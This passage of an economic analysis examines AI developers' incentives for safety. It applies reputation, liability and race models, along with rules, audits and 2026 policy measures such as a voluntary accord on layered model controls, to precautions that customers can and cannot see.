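Publicity also affects how customers react to safety problems. Chinese car buyers barely respond to vehicle recalls, but they buy fewer cars when official news outlets report safety recalls in the United States. Customers may similarly ignore a technical report about an AI incident but react to a television story about a smaller one.

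Public stands on safety affect perceived quality without changing the product. In Zou's survey, Claude led on trust but ChatGPT had far more users. The survey came before Amodei's essays about pacing AI development and before Anthropic's announced delay, so it can't show whether either won customers.

A public stand on safety that costs a developer nothing should persuade nobody, because a careless developer could take the same stand. A delay is harder to imitate. By the earlier estimate, one release that arrives six weeks late costs a developer 260 million dollars. The developer would recover that loss if the delay convinced enough customers to raise its score by 1.2% for a year. That is a modest increase, but customers would have to know about the delay, believe it made the product safer and care enough to switch.

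### Can reputation close the gap?

Many economists would reply that customers don't need to see a precaution if they can see its results and decide whether to buy again. Subscribers pay every month, so a developer that cuts safety spending could lose years of income from each customer it disappoints.

Ganuza, Gomez and Robles (2013), in *Product Liability versus Reputation*, worked out when this threat is enough. In their model a firm sells to a customer in every period and secretly chooses whether to take care. Care costs $c$ per period. A careless firm always has an accident, and a careful one still has an accident with probability $\pi$. After an accident the customer, who can't tell which kind of firm it was, stops buying for $T$ periods and then returns. The firm takes care only if

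$$(1-\pi)\,\delta\;\frac{(1-\delta^{T})(P-c)}{1-(1-\pi)\delta-\pi\delta^{T+1}} \;\ge\; c$$

where $P$ is the price and $\delta$ is how much the firm values a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. The left side is the future profit that carelessness puts at risk. The table gives our calculation of the shortest boycott that works if care costs 6 dollars and $\delta$ is 0.9.

| Chance that a careful firm has an accident | Boycott needed at a price of $10 | Boycott needed at a price of $9 |
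|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 periods | 4 periods |
| 20% | 4 periods | 8 periods |
| 30% | 11 periods | No boycott is long enough |
| 35% | No boycott is long enough | No boycott is long enough |

Reputation also has a drawback, because customers sometimes punish a firm that did nothing wrong. At a price of 10 dollars and a 30% chance of an accident, customers would boycott a careful firm about three quarters of the time. Both sides lose during a boycott, since the customer goes without a product worth buying. Ganuza and colleagues therefore argue that legal liability and reputation support each other. If a careless firm also expected to pay 4 dollars in damages after an accident, the necessary boycott at the same 30% accident risk would fall from 11 periods to 2.

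For everyday errors, AI developers are in a better position than the firms in this model. A regular user sees hundreds of answers and can judge how often they are wrong instead of reacting to a single mistake. Reputation should work well for code that must run and fairly well for facts that people can look up.

Reputation works badly as an incentive to prevent rare disasters, because the model's assumption that carelessness always causes an accident no longer holds. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 100 million dollars a year and reduces the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. For reputation alone to justify the safeguard, a disaster would have to cost the developer 100 billion dollars, or three years of its revenue in our example. A developer without the safeguard would go 500 years on average before its first disaster, so customers can learn almost nothing from a clean record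 of five or ten years.

Competition can further weaken the incentive that reputation gives firms to invest in safety. In *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2017) model this incentive among several firms whose products differ somewhat. When the products become more alike, a firm gains less by keeping its reputation, and the level of legal liability that is best for society rises. In the 2015 working paper, they explain that closer competition lowers prices, so each customer a firm keeps is worth less. In the table above, a one-dollar price cut makes reputation useless at a 30% chance of accidents.

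In the contest formulas, sharper competition makes a visible safety improvement more valuable because the improvement wins more customers from rivals. But when customers can't see the improvement and developers make it only for fear of losing repeat business, sharper competition can make it less valuable by reducing the profit on each customer.

The number of competitors has a less predictable effect. Chen and Hua find that having more rivals reduces the benefit of a good reputation but can either raise or lower what a firm would gain by cutting back on safety. The value of a reputation also depends on future profits. If laboratories are holding prices down now to attract users who will later find it hard to leave, as Lisk suggested, their reputations may be worth more than today's margins imply. But these users would also be less able to punish a developer.

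Customers might be able to use price to judge safety that they can't see. *Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1995) models a single firm whose customers infer safety from the price it charges. A safer product has a higher price when the firm bears little of the cost of accidents, and a lower price when it bears most of the cost. Buyers therefore need to know who pays for accidents to infer safety from price. This is especially hard with AI because prices also reflect capability, computing costs and attempts to win market share.

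Reputation also depends on customers blaming the right company. If a disaster makes people distrust AI in general, every developer's perceived quality falls by the same proportion and market shares don't change. Suppose three equally large developers share a 100-billion-dollar market, and a disaster caused by one of them shrinks it by 3 billion. Each loses 1 billion, so each has only a third of the industry's commercial incentive to prevent such a disaster. A careful developer also loses money when its rivals cause one.

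## Rules, audits and agreements that change the cost of each kind

A government, an auditor or an agreement among rivals can change what a precaution costs a developer by changing one of the terms in the cost formula. With the developer's own avoided losses and the visibility of the benefit included, one more unit of a precaution has a net cost of

$$c - \ell + V r\,p(1-p)\,(d - v\,g)$$

Here $c$ is the amount spent and $\ell$ is the loss the developer itself avoids, such as the cost of a lawsuit. As before, $d$ is the damage to the score, $g$ is the benefit customers would reward if they saw all of it, and $v$ is the fraction they notice.

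Subsidies lower $c$, and liability, the legal duty to pay for damage, raises $\ell$. Research into better methods lowers $d$, especially if developers share the results. Disclosure and audits raise $v$ by showing customers a benefit they couldn't see before. A requirement that binds every developer removes the whole market term, because all the scores change together.

To compare these interventions, take the slowing unit from the three-developer example, which costs 100 million dollars and lowers the score by 0.5%. Suppose it also has a benefit that would add 0.4% to the score if customers saw it, but they currently see none of it.

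| Intervention | Net cost at $r = 1$ | Net cost at $r = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $211 million | $433 million |
| A subsidy pays half the outlay | $161 million | $383 million |
| Liability adds $50 million to the developer's avoided losses | $161 million | $383 million |
| An audit shows customers half the benefit | $167 million | $300 million |
| A shared method halves the damage to the score | $156 million | $267 million |
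| Rivals must take the same precaution | $100 million | $100 million |

The sizes of these changes are invented, so the table can't show which intervention is best. But the subsidy and the liability save the developer 50 million dollars whether the contest's sharpness $r$ is 1 or 3, while the audit and the shared method save three times as much at $r = 3$ as at $r = 1$. The common requirement reduces the cost to the outlay at any sharpness.

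### When every developer must do the same

If a precaution lowers all three developers' scores by 0.5%, from 100 to 99.5, each still has a third of the market. Shares also stay the same if the developers start out unequal. With scores of 100, 100 and 110, the leader has 35.5% of the market before and after a 0.5% fall. If only one of three equal developers took the precaution, it would have 99.5 out of 299.5 and would lose 111 million dollars of market value.

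The protection weakens if one rival is exempt, perhaps because it is in another country. Each of the two bound developers then loses about $56 million of market value, and the exempt one gains $111 million. Customers may also buy less when every product gets worse. If the market shrank by 0.1%, each developer would lose $33 million even with an unchanged share.

A common requirement also gives developers a reason to cheat. At $r = 1$, a developer that secretly skipped the precaution would save its 100 million dollar cost and take 111 million dollars of market value from compliant rivals, so the expected penalty must exceed 211 million dollars to deter cheating. If inspectors caught one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed 844 million dollars at $r = 1$ and 1.7 billion at $r = 3$.

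A common requirement raises the cost of a quality-raising precaution, the opposite of its effect on delays. The unit that cost 56 million dollars net at $r = 1$ costs the full 100 million once every developer has to buy it, because none can win customers with something they all offer. At $r = 3$, a gain of 33 million becomes a cost of 100 million. Developers may therefore welcome a common rule on delays and oppose one on the reliability work that sets them apart. A budget at the neutral mix costs the same with or without a common rule.

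Under a common rule, developers have a reason to keep better methods secret. A developer that found a way to halve the damage a required precaution does to its score would gain about $56 million as long as its rivals didn't learn the method. A government that funds such research can require publication in return.

### Standards for developers and for the firms that build on their models

A rule can bind the company that trains a general model, the company that adapts it for a particular use, or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled what happens when the rule binds only the adapting company, which they call the specialist.

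In the simplest version of their game, the general developer first brings the technology to some level of safety, and the specialist then raises it further. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. The product earns revenue equal to its final level of safety, and the two companies split that revenue in proportions they agreed on beforehand. The table gives our calculation for an equal split.

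| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, a developer that did no safety work would end up with a product at a safety level of 0.25, because the specialist would add only that much, and its revenue would halve. A rule requiring the finished product to reach 0.49 removes this risk. The developer can do no safety work, and the specialist must make up the difference or abandon the product. The specialist earns just enough to carry on, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

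With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and the weakest lowers safety by almost a quarter. A minimum above the unregulated level of 0.5 can't backfire. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak minimum backfires in this game for every fixed revenue split that gives both companies something. They also solved nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and found the same effect there.

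A rule that binds both companies can leave both better off. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company earns more. A promise could not have produced this result, because once the developer had done its half of the work, the specialist would have earned more by adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest that companies sometimes ask for regulation partly because the law makes their partners keep the agreement.

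Tsoy finds that weak safety rules don't backfire in a model of a similar supply chain, and attributes the difference to the simple cost function of Laufer and colleagues and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The difference seems to depend mainly on the cost of safety work. In Tsoy's model, each further example of safety data costs a firm the same amount, so a firm that wants 10,000 examples will collect them all if the provider of the model collects none. The provider can therefore already leave the work to the firms, and a weak rule gives it no new opportunity to do so. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, the specialist's costs rise steeply, so it won't do the safety work the provider leaves undone unless the law forces it to.

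Which model fits depends on the precaution. A travel agency can probably teach a chatbot to avoid legal advice at a steady cost per example. Making the chatbot resist hidden instructions would be much harder if the developer had neglected the problem, so a weak rule that applies only to the agency is more likely to backfire in that case.

### Minimum standards, fines and subsidies

Tsoy also examines stricter rules. If a firm would collect 10,000 examples without regulation, a minimum of 8,000 changes nothing. If the learning parameter $\beta$ is one half, a minimum of 11,000 raises the firm's combined bill for accidents and data by only 0.2%, because the extra examples reduce accident costs by almost as much as they cost to collect. A minimum of 16,000 raises the bill by 6% and cuts the cost of accidents by a fifth. A minimum of 40,000 halves the cost of accidents but raises the bill by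 67%, and some firms might stop using AI instead of paying it.

A rule can instead require the provider to collect a minimum amount of data. Firms then collect less themselves, so the provider in the earlier illustration would need more than 100 million examples before the finished product became any safer. Tsoy shows that a lower, moderate minimum still raises the industry's total profit while the firms are collecting data of their own, because it supplies data that they fail to pay for jointly.

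Fines and subsidies change how much data firms want. A fine that doubles the cost of avoidable accidents raises that amount to about 15,900 examples, as calculated earlier, and so does a subsidy that pays half the price of each example. The fine costs taxpayers nothing but reduces the firms' profits. The subsidy protects those profits, but about 63% of the money pays for data the firms would have collected anyway. It also gives the provider less reason to collect data, since the firms can get their own more cheaply. With the same illustrative numbers, if firms were still collecting data too, the provider would collect only a quarter as much as before, but the total would rise because the firms would more than make up the difference.

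Tsoy finds that if the law only divides existing damages differently between the provider and the firms, the provider raises its fees to compensate and safety stays the same. New liability encourages safety work by making avoidable accidents more expensive, but it also adds a cost for accidents that no training can prevent, which makes the business smaller and less able to pay for safety.

Liability works best for harms that care can reduce. Suppose a customer would pay at most 1 for a unit, and 0.4 of that remains after unavoidable costs. If new liability doubles the cost of avoidable accidents and adds 0.02 to unavoidable costs, firms want 53% more safety data. If it instead raises the cost of avoidable accidents by only 5% and adds 0.04 to unavoidable costs, they want about 4% less.

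Tsoy's results don't cover catastrophes, where liability has another limit because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a disaster would do 10 trillion dollars of damage, the developer is worth 1 trillion, and a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard prevents an expected 10 billion dollars of damage a year, but it lowers the developer's expected liability by at most 1 billion. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, so a real standard would do less than Tsoy's figures suggest if inspectors missed violations.

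### A common speed limit in a race

A common rule could also limit speed. In the model of three racing laboratories, Gan compares letting each laboratory choose its own pace with a rule that sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff. The model's takeoff period runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists.

| Arrangement | Computing power in capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
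|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Laboratories choose freely, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These are illustrative calibrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the sharpness of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose a research share of 50%. The laboratories' final payoff excludes revenue from customers and the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A research share of 0.06% doesn't amount to a complete stop, because computing power in the model doubles every six months, so the laboratories have almost 3,000 times as much after 69 months.

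The common rule changes the result because it removes the same market term as in the three-developer example. Gan measures danger as the total hazard accumulated over the takeoff period. Under the common rule, a laboratory accepts another month of delay if the month lowers this total by at least 0.0025, which covers the cost of receiving profits later. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 again covers the delay in profits, 0.005 arises because each laboratory bears only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 0.075 offsets the prize it would lose to its rivals.

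Gan finds that removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if this is done before laboratories count all the danger they create. If they already count it, removing the prize closes only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%.

Requiring all laboratories to do more safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than holding them to a common speed, because a requirement removes the competitive loss only from the activity it covers. As described earlier, racing laboratories speed up when all of them must spend 25% of their computing power on safety research, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75.0% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common speed, it is 4.1%.

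One laboratory slowing down doesn't help much either. If it alone slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% as large as when the rule binds every laboratory.

Sharing capability research could remove the prize for arriving first without limiting how fast laboratories work. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would choose the coordinated pace on its own. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches rivals abroad. Publishing a safety method, by contrast, lowers $d$ for everyone but doesn't change the prize for arriving first.

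### When rivals slow down without a government

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps it, so none can punish a rival that speeds up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can set their speed anywhere from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 and change it at any moment. The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed speed $u < 1$. When the more advanced firm is above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Each firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

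The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as the constant rate of disaster that would hurt a firm as much as the actual rate, which rises over time. If this constant rate is below $(1-u)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms race. If it is above $(1-u)\alpha$, both firms keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between the two values, either can be an equilibrium. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and safety advancing at half the maximum speed of capability, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

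In the middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a danger of 0.9 in which one firm has a small lead. If its rival would stop at the safe level after catching up, the leader does best to slow down and wait. If the rival would race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing at once, a difference of only 1.5% but enough to start a race.

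When safety progress is faster, a smaller danger is enough to make the firms slow down. If $u$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in this example, the boundaries fall much lower, to 0.1 and 0.2. A subsidy for safety research can therefore encourage firms to slow down as well as lower the cost of a precaution. But a measure that made disasters less likely without speeding up safety progress could move the firms from the range where they slow down into the range where they race.

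Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can speed up in private and build a lead before its rival finds out. We can use their formula to calculate how long a firm could hide its newest models before cooperation broke down. A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per period. With a constant danger of 0.6, cooperation survives only if models stay hidden for less than 0.09 of a period. The limit rises to 0.27 at a danger of 0.75 and to 0.61 at 0.9. At a danger of 1 or more, the firms can keep to the safe pace however long models stay hidden.

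Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In their model each team chooses its level of safety once, so knowing that a rival is close only increases the temptation to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can respond to what they see, which makes cheating less profitable. Transparency seems likely to help if laboratories can observe each other early enough to react, and to do harm if the race is nearly over. Even when transparency helps, it only makes restraint possible, because when firms can hide their AI systems, both firms racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay before rivals see those systems.

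### Three measures from 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, mainly concerns precautions that customers can't see. According to Gan, who analyses its text, each company is to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons
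- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results, so the audits do little to raise $v$. Customers may trust a company more just for having an auditor, but all six companies will have one, so having one can't help a signatory win customers from the others. The accord could lower $d$, because the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and can share what works. Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, although the companies' commitments cover safety controls and not speed.

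The accord also doesn't remove the market term for slowing precautions, because it is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't cover speed. A signatory that quietly skipped the unit of slowing precautions in our example would still be 211 million dollars better off at $r = 1$. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. In Gan's model, even that wouldn't slow the race, because each laboratory could still choose its own speed.

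An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers of advanced AI to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The period was 90 days in earlier drafts. If the access period overlaps with a developer's own testing, it may not delay the release. If it does delay a release that would raise the score by 10%, it costs one of our three developers about $183 million for a 30-day delay and $548 million for a 90-day delay. Access is voluntary, so a developer that complies bears that cost alone unless its rivals comply too.

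Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and can see its unreleased models, can change the incentives for both kinds of precaution, depending on whom they tell. If they publish a finding that a developer's agents resist hidden instructions, customers can reward a precaution that they couldn't judge for themselves. If they tell rivals how capable the unreleased models are, they shorten the period in which a developer can race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR as an evaluator that could do this. An evaluator that reports only to the developer's managers has neither effect, though its warnings might persuade them that an accident is more likely than they had thought.

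### Whether required measures crowd out the rest

Rules and audits tend to cover what an outsider can check, such as published reports, completed tests and documented procedures. Critics can therefore object that a developer will move staff to these tasks from work that nobody checks, leaving the public less safe. The models above partly support this worry. In Tsoy's model, firms collect less data when the provider has to collect more. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, the developer stops its safety work when the law makes the specialist responsible.

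We can estimate the effect with the earlier example, in which managers of a 100-person safety team put 67 people on visible work and 33 on unseen work. Suppose a new rule requires reports that take 20 people to write. If the reports replace existing visible work, unseen work keeps its 33 people. If the reports are extra work and the developer can't hire, 80 people remain for everything else. The managers still divide them two to one, which leaves 27 on unseen work, about a fifth fewer. Reporting rules can therefore crowd out unseen work, but only to a limited extent. The effect is largest when a rule requires paperwork that neither customers nor the developer's own engineers need.

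Rules can also cover safety work that customers can't yet see, and an audit can examine that neglected work directly. Suppose a developer's managers value a 1% increase in unseen work at 11 million dollars and a 1% increase in visible work at 22 million. If a published audit lets customers see enough of the unseen work to raise that first figure to 22 million, the managers will split the team evenly between the two.

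The audit matters more as competition intensifies. At $r = 3$, only 14 people do unseen work without the audit, and 40 do with it. With the audit, the customers' part of the value triples to 33 million dollars, so unseen work is worth 44 million, compared with 66 million for visible work.

Developers will learn what the auditor measures. If the auditor counts the tests a laboratory runs, laboratories will run many easy tests. A rule can also require a minimum amount of staff or computing power for work that nobody can score, as Gan does by imposing a safety share on every laboratory. An inspector can check spending on safety research more easily than its quality, but a developer that resents the requirement may assign its weakest researchers to the work.
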